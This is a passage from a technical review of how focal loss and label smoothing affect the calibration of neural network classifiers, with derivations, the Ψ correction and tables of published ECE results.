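$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

They state the result for the last layer's weights. By the chain rule, the same factor multiplies an example's gradient for every parameter in the network, because the loss depends on the parameters only through p. Focal loss therefore changes the length of each example's gradient but not its direction. For γ = 1, the factor equals 1 at p = 1/e (about 0.37). Focal loss gives larger gradients than cross-entropy when p is below this value and smaller gradients when p is above it.

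| Probability of the true class | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.046 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.094 | 0.0015 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.029 | 0.004 | below 0.000001 |

With γ = 3, focal loss gives an example at p = 0.9 a gradient about 260 times smaller than cross-entropy does. The loss also becomes negligible at a much smaller logit gap. With two classes, it falls to 0.01 at a gap of about 0.8 and to 0.001 at about 1.6, compared with 4.6 and 6.9 for cross-entropy. In principle the gap still grows without limit, but so slowly that training ends long before the network becomes as confident as it would under cross-entropy.

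The weights of the ResNet-50 followed this pattern. Mukhoti and colleagues measured the norm, or overall size, of the last layer's weights during training with cross-entropy and with γ set to 1, 2 and 3. The focal loss networks had larger weights at first, as expected from a factor above 1 at low p. The order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, when the cross-entropy network became miscalibrated. The gradients were similar in size at epoch 10 but consistently smaller under focal loss later. The features entering the last layer were smaller under focal loss throughout training, and smaller still for higher γ, so the effect extended beyond the last layer.

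Weight decay and batch normalisation complicate such measurements in a deep network, so Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the comparison with a two-weight logistic regression that used neither. Cross-entropy and focal loss with γ = 1 produced the same decision boundary, but cross-entropy produced much larger weights. The model trained with cross-entropy was also more than 90% confident in nearly all its mistakes, while the model trained with focal loss was much less confident in its own. This is good evidence about the weights but weak evidence about calibration, because the researchers had flipped 10% of the labels in data with well-separated classes. A calibrated model would also have been about 90% confident in most of its mistakes.

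The gradient factor also limits how large γ can usefully be. At γ = 7, it has dropped to 0.046 when p is 0.5. Mukhoti and colleagues warn that gradients then vanish while the predictions are still ambiguous, and training fails. To keep larger updates for badly misclassified examples, they propose choosing each example's γ from its current p. Their preferred schedule, FLSD-53, uses γ = 5 when p is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. The threshold comes from the gradient factor, which is close to 1 at p = 0.2 for γ = 5 and at p = 0.25 for γ = 3.

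FLSD-53 is very close to a fixed γ of 3. The two differ only for examples with p below 0.2, where FLSD-53 uses γ = 5. This raises the gradient by at most 10% when p is below about 0.13, and lowers it by up to 13% when p is between about 0.13 and 0.2. Later methods adapt γ during training according to the measured calibration.

Focal loss gives easy examples less weight, while inverse focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 + p)^γ and so gives them more. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, note that researchers have reported better calibration with both losses. Giving hard examples more weight therefore cannot explain all of these results. The slower growth of the logits is a more specific explanation, and it applies to focal loss but not to its inverse.

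### The curvature account

Kimura and Naganuma offer a third explanation, based on the curvature of the loss surface. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters change. Researchers usually measure it by the largest eigenvalue or the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

One of Kimura and Naganuma's two theoretical arguments starts from the entropy bound and treats training with focal loss as maximising entropy, so it has the same weakness as that step. The other expands the loss around the best-fitting parameters. For cross-entropy, the leading term that varies is quadratic and describes the curvature. They obtain the same term for focal loss, multiplied by (1 − p)^γ, which shrinks as γ grows. Their calculation treats this multiplier as a constant, but it also changes with the parameters. For a single example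 at a point where its gradient is zero, the full calculation gives the multiplier g(p, γ) instead. At p = 0.9 and γ = 2, g is 0.029 rather than 0.01, which is still a large reduction. At low p, however, g exceeds 1, so focal loss increases the curvature.

In their CIFAR-100 experiments, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian on validation data fell steadily as γ rose in every image network, including a vision transformer. If they computed the Hessian from the focal loss, part of this fall is automatic, since multiplying a loss by a small number also shrinks its curvature. ECE was lowest at a γ of about 3 or 4 for most networks, and at about 10 for the vision transformer, well beyond the point where Mukhoti and colleagues expected training to fail. Above these values, ECE rose again while curvature kept falling.

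Kimura and Naganuma also trained a small two-layer network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy plus a direct penalty on the trace of the Hessian. Stronger penalties gave lower ECE. This suggests that reducing curvature can improve calibration without focal loss, at least in a very small network. But the CIFAR-100 results show that low curvature alone does not ensure good calibration. A simpler reading of those results is that raising γ keeps lowering confidence, which first reduces overconfidence and then produces underconfidence.

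### Results with and without temperature scaling

The main evidence for focal loss as a calibration method still comes from experiments that Mukhoti and colleagues published in 2020. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. They also trained text networks on 20 Newsgroups, which contains about 20,000 messages on 20 topics, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains sentences from film reviews, here labelled positive or negative. The text networks were a convolutional network and a Tree-LSTM, which processes a sentence along its grammatical structure. Both started from pre-trained word vectors, but the rest of their weights were trained from scratch, so none of the results come from a fine-tuned transformer.

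Each cell of the table gives the ECE in percentage points before and after temperature scaling, with the temperature in brackets. The researchers chose the temperature that minimised validation ECE rather than validation NLL, the usual choice. The image results are for a ResNet-50.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 → 1.35 (2.5) | 17.52 → 3.42 (2.1) | 15.32 → 5.48 (1.4) | 17.92 → 2.39 (3.4) | 7.37 → 2.62 (1.8) |
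| Focal, γ = 1 | 3.42 → 1.08 (1.6) | 12.86 → 2.30 (1.5) | 7.61 → 3.29 (1.2) | 15.06 → 2.14 (2.6) | 6.78 → 3.29 (1.6) |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 2.36 → 0.91 (1.2) | 8.61 → 2.24 (1.3) | 3.02 → 3.02 (1.0) | 12.10 → 3.22 (1.6) | 3.05 → 3.05 (1.0) |
| Focal, γ = 3 | 1.48 → 1.42 (1.1) | 5.13 → 1.97 (1.1) | 1.87 → 1.87 (1.0) | 8.67 → 3.51 (1.5) | 16.05 → 1.78 (0.5) |
| FLSD-53 | 1.55 → 0.95 (1.1) | 4.50 → 2.00 (1.1) | 1.76 → 1.76 (1.0) | 6.92 → 2.19 (1.5) | 9.19 → 1.83 (0.7) |

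Focal loss greatly reduced ECE on image classification before temperature scaling. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 17.52 points with cross-entropy to 4.50 with FLSD-53, while the error rate barely changed, from 23.30% to 23.22%. For three other architectures on the same dataset, ECE fell from 15–21 points to 3–9. Temperature scaling removed most of the difference for the ResNet-50, leaving ECE at 3.42 points with cross-entropy and 2.00 with FLSD-53.

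Stopping cross-entropy training early improves calibration but lowers accuracy, and the resulting network was still less calibrated and less accurate than one trained with focal loss. At the epoch with the lowest validation ECE, Mukhoti and colleagues measured a test ECE of 1.69 points and an error rate of 7.34% for cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, against 0.85 points and 5.52% for FLSD-53. The FLSD-53 network could also train for about a hundred epochs longer before its calibration got worse.

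On CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy ResNet-50 gave 95.93% of test images a confidence above 0.99, but only 96.72% of those predictions were right. The focal loss network gave 46.31% of the images a confidence above 0.99 and was right on 99.57% of them. After temperature scaling, the focal loss network had more images above 0.99, at 14.27% compared with 7.33% for cross-entropy. The cross-entropy network needed a temperature of 2.5, which lowered the confidence of its correct predictions as well as its mistakes, while the focal loss network needed only 1.1.

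The text results are less favourable to focal loss. On 20 Newsgroups, FLSD-53 reduced ECE from 17.92 points with cross-entropy to 6.92, but the error rate rose from 26.68% to 27.98%. After temperature scaling, the two losses had almost the same ECE, and cross-entropy had the lower NLL, at 0.88 against 0.94. Cross-entropy also had the lower NLL after scaling on SST, at 0.41 against 0.50. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, however, FLSD-53 had the lower NLL, at 0.88 against 1.07.

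On SST, setting γ too high made the network underconfident. With γ = 3, ECE before temperature scaling rose to 16.05 points, more than double the figure for cross-entropy. The best temperature was 0.5, which doubles the logits. The ECE also exceeded the error rate of 12.19%, which overconfidence alone cannot cause. If the network was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 72% and its accuracy about 88%. With γ = 2, the same architecture had an ECE of 3.05 points and needed no temperature correction.

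For every dataset in the table, the temperature falls or stays level as γ rises, so a higher γ consistently means smaller logits. How far γ needs to rise differs between datasets, and the temperature under cross-entropy does not predict this well. Tiny-ImageNet needed a lower temperature than SST under cross-entropy, yet γ = 3 suited it well. On SST, FLSD-53 did better than a fixed γ of 3, at 9.19 points against 16.05, but worse than cross-entropy. Since FLSD-53 and the fixed γ of 3 produce such similar gradients, some of the gap between them may be chance variation between training runs. Mukhoti and colleagues' confidence intervals for their image networks come from resampling and do not measure this variation.

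The only transformer in these experiments translated English into German. Mukhoti and colleagues trained it from scratch and measured the calibration of its next-token predictions. With cross-entropy, ECE was 10.16 points before temperature scaling and 2.59 after. With focal loss at γ = 1, the mildest setting they tried, ECE was 1.69 and the best temperature was 1, so temperature scaling left it unchanged. Translation quality was practically the same, with scores of 26.31 and 26.39 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Many sentences have several good translations, so even a perfect model could not predict every next token with certainty. In that respect, the task is more like the 100 indistinguishable inputs, where focal loss lowers confidence even at the optimum, than like an image dataset that a network can fit completely.

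## Why focal loss aims at the wrong probabilities and can still calibrate well

When a network cannot fit every training label, focal loss is lowest at probabilities that differ from the true ones. For the 100 indistinguishable inputs of which 80 are positive, the prediction that minimizes it is well below 0.8. Yet Mukhoti and colleagues got better-calibrated image networks with focal loss than with cross-entropy, which is lowest at the true probabilities. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) derives how far focal loss shifts the probabilities and suggests why the shift can help.

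### The right class with the wrong probability

A loss is classification-calibrated if the prediction that minimises its expected value always ranks the most probable class first. Despite the name, this property concerns accuracy, not confidence. Strict properness is a stronger condition, which requires that only the true probabilities minimise the expected loss. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that focal loss is classification-calibrated for every γ, because its minimiser keeps the classes in their true order, but strictly proper only at γ = 0, where it equals cross-entropy. The accuracy guarantee covers only the exact minimiser. In their experiments, the test error of a small ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 rose from 12.58% with cross-entropy to 13.95% with focal loss at γ = 3.

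Under cross-entropy, the positives among the 100 inputs push the logit up and the negatives push it down, and the two sides balance at a prediction of 0.8, where each totals 16. Focal loss multiplies each push by the gradient factor from the previous section. With γ = 2, that factor is 0.11 for the positives, whose true class has a probability of 0.8, and 1.16 for the negatives, whose true class has a probability of 0.2. The upward pushes now total 1.8 and the downward ones 18.5, so training lowers the prediction until the two sides balance at about 0.627, where each totals 10.7.

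Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that, with two classes, the focal minimiser is underconfident for every γ above 0, unless the true probabilities are equal or one of them is 1. The table, calculated from their formula, gives the true probability that corresponds to each output of a two-class network at the minimum of focal loss.

| Output of the network | True probability, γ = 1 | True probability, γ = 2 | True probability, γ = 3 |
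|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.997 | 0.9997 |

With γ = 2, sending every case with confidence below 0.9 to a human reviewer would mean reviewing predictions that are right 98% of the time.

With many classes, the minimiser can also be overconfident, but only when its top probability is low. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that it is underconfident whenever the top output is between 0.5 and 1. For γ = 1, they also proved that it is underconfident from an output of about 0.37 upwards and overconfident at about 0.14 or below, unless all the possible classes are tied. In between, the direction of the error depends on the probabilities of the other classes. Suppose a network with 100 classes gives 0.10 to one of them and splits the rest equally among the other 99. If it has minimised focal loss with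 γ = 1, the true probability of the top class is only 0.092. This overconfidence is small, and with only five classes they found it only at γ of 0.03 or less.

Komisarenko and Kull state the opposite, that correcting a focal minimiser never lowers its top probability. The 100-class example contradicts this. Their proof treats a function as concave from 0 to 1, but it is convex at small probabilities. The error makes little difference to most text classifiers, which have few classes and usually give the top one more than half the probability.

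Shah and colleagues (2026) proved that focal loss has a unique minimiser and described its shape for any number of classes. In general, focal loss lowers large probabilities and raises moderate ones. As γ grows, the minimiser approaches equal probabilities for all classes that can occur, regardless of their true probabilities. A network that reached the minimum at a very high γ would therefore still rank the classes correctly, but its highest probability would be only slightly above those of the other possible classes.

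### Recovering the true probabilities

Since the distortion follows a known formula, it is possible to undo it. Let η be the true distribution and p the prediction that minimises the expected focal loss. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one class to another cannot reduce the loss, so the quantity

$$\frac{\eta_k\, g(p_k,\gamma)}{p_k}$$

has the same value for every class that can occur. Here g is again the gradient factor. For cross-entropy, g is 1 everywhere, and the condition reduces to p = η. For focal loss, solving for η gives the transformation that Charoenphakdee and colleagues call Ψ:

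$$\eta_k = \Psi_k(p) = \frac{p_k / g(p_k,\gamma)}{\sum_{j} p_j / g(p_j,\gamma)}$$

When the model predicts 0.627 for the positive class at γ = 2, g is 0.357 for that class and 0.854 for the negative class. Dividing each class's predicted probability by its g gives 0.627/0.357 = 1.75 and 0.373/0.854 = 0.44. Normalizing these values recovers the true probability of the positive class, 1.75/(1.75 + 0.44) = 0.80.

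The gradient factor measures how much focal loss changes the slope of cross-entropy at each probability. It appears in Ψ because the slope determines where the gradients from different examples balance. The slope also determines the size of the training steps, so the same change to the loss both shifts the optimum and slows the growth of the logits.

Ψ never changes the predicted class. It also has no parameters to fit, so it needs no held-out data. Not every loss has such a correction. Minimising the hinge loss, which is used to train support vector machines, also gives the right class, but no transformation of the minimiser recovers the probabilities.

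Charoenphakdee and colleagues checked the formula by training small networks on generated data with one input feature, three classes and known class probabilities. Cross-entropy recovered the true probabilities well. Focal loss led to about the same error rate, but its top probabilities were too low, and lower at γ = 5 than at γ = 1. Temperature scaling narrowed the gap but left it large, while applying Ψ removed almost all of the error. These networks had come close to the true minimum of focal loss, as the derivation requires, but a large network trained on a small dataset may be far from it.

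### A proper loss with a built-in temperature

Komisarenko and Kull arrived at the same transformation from another direction. They proved that focal loss is a proper loss L* applied to a transformed prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}}(p, y) = \mathcal{L}^{*}\bigl(\Psi(p), y\bigr)$$

Training with focal loss is thus equivalent to adding a fixed layer Ψ after the softmax and training the whole network with L*. The loss values and gradients are identical. Because L* is proper, training moves the output of Ψ towards the true probabilities. But the user reads the softmax output, before Ψ is applied. Since Ψ normally raises confidence, the softmax output is less confident than the output of Ψ. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bao and Charoenphakdee that likewise describes focal loss as a variant of a proper scoring rule.

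With two classes, Ψ is almost exactly temperature scaling with T below 1. Komisarenko and Kull searched for the temperature that came closest to Ψ at each γ and found a nearly straight line,

$$\frac{1}{T} \approx 0.95\,\gamma + 0.85$$

with a largest error below 0.001 in probability between Ψ and its closest temperature. At γ = 2 the line gives 1/T = 2.75, which turns the output of 0.627 into 0.81 instead of the exact 0.80. They also proved that Ψ always lies between two temperature scalings, one with 1/T = γ + 1 and the other with 1/T = γ + 1 − ½ log(γ + 1). For γ = 2 these are 3 and 2.45.

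Shah and colleagues support this with a proof that the two-class minimiser lies between the distributions obtained by dividing the true distribution's logits by γ and by γ + 1. For a true probability of 0.8 and γ = 2, this puts the output between 0.61 and 0.67. Komisarenko and Kull's bounds narrow that range to between 0.61 and 0.64, but Shah and colleagues' bounds are tighter when γ exceeds about 6.4.

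The match with temperature scaling is looser when there are more classes. For three classes, Komisarenko and Kull found 1/T ≈ 0.64γ + 0.91, with errors of up to 8 percentage points at high γ. For four classes, they found 1/T ≈ 0.47γ + 0.85. The looser match may explain why a single temperature did not correct the three-class networks of Charoenphakdee and colleagues. The slopes fall as classes are added, so the same γ lowers confidence more with two classes than with four. At γ = 3, the closest temperature is 0.27 for two classes, 0.35 for three and 0.44 for four.

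### How overfitting can offset the shift

Large networks trained on small datasets are usually overconfident on new data, and focal loss lowers their confidence. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proposed that focal loss calibrates well because these two errors cancel. If so, confidence should be about right at some value of γ, with the network still overconfident below that value and underconfident above it.

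Komisarenko and Kull illustrate the same idea with rough numbers. Networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 on held-out data. For the usual values of γ, they treated Ψ as roughly equivalent to temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5. If overfitting inflates the logits by the same factor under both losses, a focal loss network needs a temperature equal to the product of these two, or about 1. Mukhoti and colleagues had already found temperatures near 1 for most of their focal loss networks.

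A network that can fit every label still has the same optimum under both losses, because Ψ leaves a probability of 1 unchanged. But every real network stops short of that optimum, so the decomposition matters in practice. With two classes and γ = 2, a probability of 0.99 after the added layer corresponds to only about 0.85 in the softmax output that the user reads. The built-in temperature is then another way to describe the slower growth of the logits, and the amount of cancellation depends on how long training lasts.

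The assumption that overfitting inflates the logits equally under both losses is doubtful. In the two-class sentiment networks of Mukhoti and colleagues, the best temperature with cross-entropy was 1.8. Dividing 1.8 by the fitted values of 1/T predicts temperatures of 1.0, 0.65 and 0.49 for focal loss with γ = 1, 2 and 3, but the measured ones were 1.6, 1.0 and 0.5. The prediction is right at γ = 3 and much too low at γ = 1 and 2, where the networks were more confident than the argument implies. Choosing γ for this task by the formula would have given 1, although 2 was the value that needed no correction.

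The temperatures that Komisarenko and Kull measured for a ResNet-50 fit the general pattern better. On CIFAR-10, the temperature with the lowest validation ECE was 1.72 for cross-entropy and 1.13, 0.77 and 0.44 for γ = 1, 3 and 7. Confidence was therefore too high at γ = 1 and too low at γ = 3. Going from cross-entropy to γ = 3 multiplied the temperature by 0.45 on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 0.63 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 0.70 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). The effect of a given γ again weakens as the number of classes grows, although these datasets also differ in other ways.

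### Evidence from larger and smaller networks

If the two errors cancel, the best γ should be higher for networks that overfit more. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained ResNets with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10, ten times per setting, with γ from 0 to 3. ECE was lowest at γ = 0 for the 8-layer network, γ = 1 for the 20-layer one and γ = 2 for the 110-layer one. When they cut the training set to a tenth of its size, the best γ for the 110-layer network rose to 3. Larger networks and smaller datasets both make overfitting easier, so all of these changes are in the predicted direction.

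Ψ offers a second test because it removes the built-in underconfidence but not any effect of overfitting. It should help a network that is close to the focal minimum and harm one in which overconfidence from overfitting was cancelling the underconfidence. On SVHN, a larger dataset of photographed house numbers, Ψ substantially lowered ECE at every network size. On CIFAR-10, it made the 110-layer network's calibration worse, and the harm grew with network size. The low error rate on SVHN probably contributed to the difference. The 110-layer network trained with cross-entropy misclassified only 1.90% of SVHN test images, so overconfidence could have added at most about two points to its ECE, a limit that doesn't apply to underconfidence.

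In two further experiments, Charoenphakdee and colleagues reduced overconfidence by other means. In the first, they trained with label smoothing, which softens the labels, at α = 0.1. In the second, they trained normally and then fitted a temperature on held-out data by minimising focal loss instead of NLL. In both cases, a larger γ always gave a higher ECE, and applying Ψ largely reversed the increase. Fitting a temperature to focal loss on new data brings a network closer to the true focal minimum, but before Ψ was applied, this made calibration worse than no scaling at all. We would not expect that result if focal loss simply improved confidence.

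The widest test used 30 further datasets, most of them small tables of measurements, and two models too simple to overfit much: a linear model and a network with a single hidden layer of 64 units. Cross-entropy had a lower average ECE than focal loss at all three values of γ on 27 of the 30 datasets with the linear model and on 24 with the network. Most of the margins were large. On a two-class dataset of phishing websites, the linear model's ECE was 0.89 points with cross-entropy and 6.48, 12.05 and 16.74 points with focal loss at γ = 1, 2 and 3. Applying Ψ lowered the ECE at γ = 3 to 0.94 points.

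Three of the datasets contain small, equally sized images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and cursive Japanese characters (KMNIST). The table gives the average ECE in percentage points, with the lowest value before any correction in bold.

| Dataset and model | Cross-entropy | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 3 after Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | **1.27** | 5.82 | 10.27 | 14.24 | 1.43 |
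| MNIST, hidden layer | 1.04 | **0.42** | 1.67 | 3.39 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear | **1.60** | 3.38 | 7.46 | 10.78 | 4.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST, hidden layer | 3.92 | **0.92** | 4.14 | 7.36 | 5.05 |
| KMNIST, linear | 5.51 | **1.91** | 5.41 | 9.17 | 8.90 |
| KMNIST, hidden layer | 8.17 | 5.42 | 3.27 | **1.22** | 9.02 |

On each dataset, the best γ is higher for the more flexible model, as with the ResNets. In the last row, ECE keeps falling as γ increases to 3. Applying Ψ at γ = 3 then raises ECE from 1.22 to 9.02, slightly above the value for cross-entropy, because Ψ removes an error that the network's good calibration depended on.

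Cross-entropy can also leave a model underconfident. On a dataset with 26 classes of printed letters, the linear model's ECE was 10.19 points with cross-entropy and 20.88 with focal loss at γ = 3. Applying Ψ then lowered it to 5.19, about half the cross-entropy value. Training for 50 epochs with weight decay had probably left the logits too small, so the model was already underconfident with cross-entropy, and focal loss made it more so.

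### What each account predicts for a pre-trained model

According to both the entropy account of Mukhoti and colleagues and the cancellation account, focal loss usually makes predictions less confident. Shah and colleagues identified conditions under which the focal minimiser has at least as much entropy as the true distribution, which connects the two accounts. They present this as support for the entropy account, because more entropy counteracts overconfidence. But a prediction with more entropy than the true distribution is itself miscalibrated, so the extra entropy improves calibration only if something else has made the network overconfident by a similar amount.

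The difference between the two accounts matters most for a pre-trained model fine-tuned for a few epochs without much overfitting. The entropy account gives no reason to expect focal loss to harm calibration here, and it doesn't specify how much entropy is too much. The cancellation account predicts that cross-entropy will be close to calibrated and that focal loss will make the model underconfident, more so as γ rises. In a two-class task where the true probability of the more likely class is always 0.9, a model that minimized focal loss would have a confidence of 0.77 with γ = 1, 0.69 with γ = 2 and 0.65 with γ = 3. Its ECE would be about 13, 21 and 25 points, while a model that minimized cross-entropy would have an ECE of zero. Even a model that always picked the more likely class with a confidence of 1 would have an ECE of only 10 points.

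The cancellation account does not settle whether fine-tuned transformers overfit only slightly. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that a higher γ worked best with large models and small labelled datasets. Short training and small learning rates favour a lower γ. Focal loss should improve calibration for Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, where Xie and colleagues measured an ECE close to the error rate, and worsen it for the BERT and RoBERTa models that Desai and Durrett found well calibrated in-domain.

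The temperature that a cross-entropy model needs on held-out data gives some indication of which case applies. If it is already close to 1, the model has little overconfidence for focal loss to offset, and even γ = 1 is likely to be too much in a two-class task. After training with focal loss, applying Ψ is a further check that takes almost no computation. If it lowers ECE on held-out data, the model was underconfident in the way the theory describes. If it raises ECE, overfitting was offsetting at least part of the shift.

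## How label smoothing limits confidence

A network that can fit every training label minimises both cross-entropy and focal loss only by giving the true class a probability of 1. Label smoothing still uses cross-entropy but lowers the target for the true class to a number such as 0.93. The loss is then lowest when the network predicts 0.93, and higher if it predicts 0.99.

### Two ways to soften a label

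Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced the method to help an image network generalise. They replaced the one-hot label with

$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k = y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Label smoothing trains the model on the average label that would result from replacing the true label, with probability α, with a class drawn at random. Because the draw can return the true class, the target for that class is slightly above 1 − α. With three classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.933 for the true class and 0.033 for each wrong class. On ImageNet, α = 0.1 lowered the error rate from 23.1% to 22.8%.

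Another convention divides α equally among the wrong classes only, giving each α/(K−1). In the same example, the true class then has a target of 0.90 and each wrong class 0.05. It may not be clear from a paper's wording which convention it follows. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes moving probability from the true class "to all other classes", but its formula uses α/K. *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, also uses α/K and keeps the original α of 0.1.

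The difference matters when there are few classes. With three classes, an α of 0.1 shared among only the wrong classes is equivalent to an α of 0.15 under the α/K convention. With two classes, it is equivalent to 0.2. With 1,000 classes, the two conventions are practically the same.

### A finite gap between the logits

Cross-entropy against a fixed target is lowest when the prediction equals the target. Since the softmax turns a gap between two logits into a ratio of probabilities, the best gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the targets. Under the α/K convention it is

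$$z_y - z_j = \log\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K} = \log\Bigl(\frac{K}{\alpha} - K + 1\Bigr)$$

For three classes and α = 0.1, the logit gap that minimises the loss is log 28, or about 3.3. If only the wrong classes share α, the target probabilities are 0.90 for the correct class and 0.05 for each wrong class, and the gap is log 18, or about 2.9. With one-hot labels, α is zero and the gap is infinite.

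The table gives both losses for one training example with three classes, assuming that the two wrong classes have equal logits.

| Logit gap | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.551 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.240 | 0.373 |
| 3.33 | 0.933 | 0.069 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.013 | 0.347 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.534 |

Widening the gap between the true-class logit and the other logits from 3.33 to 8 lowers cross-entropy by 0.07 but raises the smoothed loss by 0.24. With label smoothing, the gradient on the true-class logit is p_y − q_y, the predicted probability minus the smoothed target. At a confidence of 0.99 and a target of 0.933, the gradient is 0.057, so the next training step lowers that logit, whereas cross-entropy would still raise it.

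Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) use Jensen's inequality in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* to show that label smoothing also makes the logits of the wrong classes equal. Cross-entropy and focal loss with one-hot labels allow these logits to differ.

Guo, Ross and colleagues solved for the optimum with weight decay added, using a simplified model in which the last layer's features can take any values. Their formula contains the same logarithm, with α replaced by α + w, where w grows with the strength of the weight decay. In this model, weight decay acts like extra smoothing and makes the gap finite even with one-hot labels. This fits the earlier finding by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues that more weight decay improves calibration.

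### The pull towards equal probabilities

Substituting the softened label into cross-entropy splits the loss in two:

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = (1-\alpha)(-\log p_y) + \alpha\Bigl(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k\Bigr)$$

The last bracket is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution u, which gives every class 1/K, and the prediction. It equals KL(u‖p) + log K. Dividing by 1 − α and dropping the constant gives a loss with the same minimum:

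$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$$

Label smoothing is therefore cross-entropy plus a penalty for departing from equal probabilities. At α = 0.1 the penalty has a weight of 1/9.

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* that reversing the KL term in label smoothing, KL(u‖p), gives an entropy penalty, KL(p‖u), which equals log K minus the entropy of the prediction. KL(u‖p) gives −log p_k the same weight for every class, even very unlikely ones, while KL(p‖u) weights each class by its predicted probability, so a class with almost no probability contributes almost nothing.

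The label smoothing penalty, KL(u‖p), and the entropy penalty, KL(p‖u), are similar for a two-class prediction of 0.8, at 0.22 and 0.19. At 0.9999 they are 3.91 and 0.69. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020) proved in *Generalized Entropy Regularization* that the label smoothing penalty becomes infinite if any class has zero probability, while the entropy penalty stays finite. Label smoothing therefore limits confidence much more strongly. When each penalty has a weight of 1/9, the loss on a two-class training example is lowest at a confidence of 0.95 with label smoothing and about 0.9999 with the entropy penalty.

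### What the loss aims at when labels are uncertain

So far the network could fit each label separately. For inputs it cannot tell apart, what matters is the average of their softened labels. If η is the true distribution, that average is

$$p_k = (1-\alpha)\,\eta_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

and because cross-entropy is proper, this is also the prediction with the lowest expected loss. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, derive the same result. *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* (2023) likewise describes smoothed logistic regression as estimating the smoothed class probabilities.

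The table compares this minimiser with that of focal loss for two classes.

| True probability of the likelier class | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

When the true probability is 0.8, focal loss with γ = 2 shifts the optimal prediction by 17 percentage points, while label smoothing with α = 0.1 shifts it by only three. Label smoothing causes the larger shift only when the true probability is above about 0.9997, reaching five points at 1.0, where focal loss causes no shift. For a task with ambiguous inputs, α = 0.1 therefore changes the optimum much less than γ = 2.

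The shift has a simple inverse, η_k = (p_k − α/K)/(1 − α), which serves the same purpose as Ψ for focal loss. Unlike Ψ, it can return values below 0 or above 1. With two classes and α = 0.1, an output of 0.97 gives an estimated true probability of 1.02.

A fixed α should make a very accurate model underconfident. Suppose a three-class model is right 99% of the time and gives every prediction the target confidence of 0.933. Its ECE is 5.7 points, compared with 1 point for an equally accurate model that always reports a confidence of 1. If the smoothed model were right 93% of the time, its ECE would be close to zero. At 85% accuracy it would be overconfident by about eight points, but a model that always reports 1 would be overconfident by 15.

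This suggests choosing α so that the target confidence matches the expected accuracy. But the rule holds only if nearly every test prediction has that confidence, and in the experiments this is often not the case.

### Calibration results for images and translation

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) carried out the first influential study of label smoothing and calibration. They trained two image networks and a translation transformer from scratch, with and without smoothing. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

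| Task and network | One-hot labels | One-hot labels with temperature scaling | Label smoothing, no scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0 | 2.1 (T = 1.9) | 2.4 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1 | 2.2 (T = 1.4) | 3.5 (α = 0.1) |
| English to German, transformer | 5.6 | 1.8 (T = 1.13) | 1.9 (α = 0.1) |

In all three cases, smoothing removed at least half of the calibration error, and temperature scaling removed slightly more. Müller and colleagues note that they did not tune α extensively on ImageNet, so smoothing with a different value might have matched temperature scaling there.

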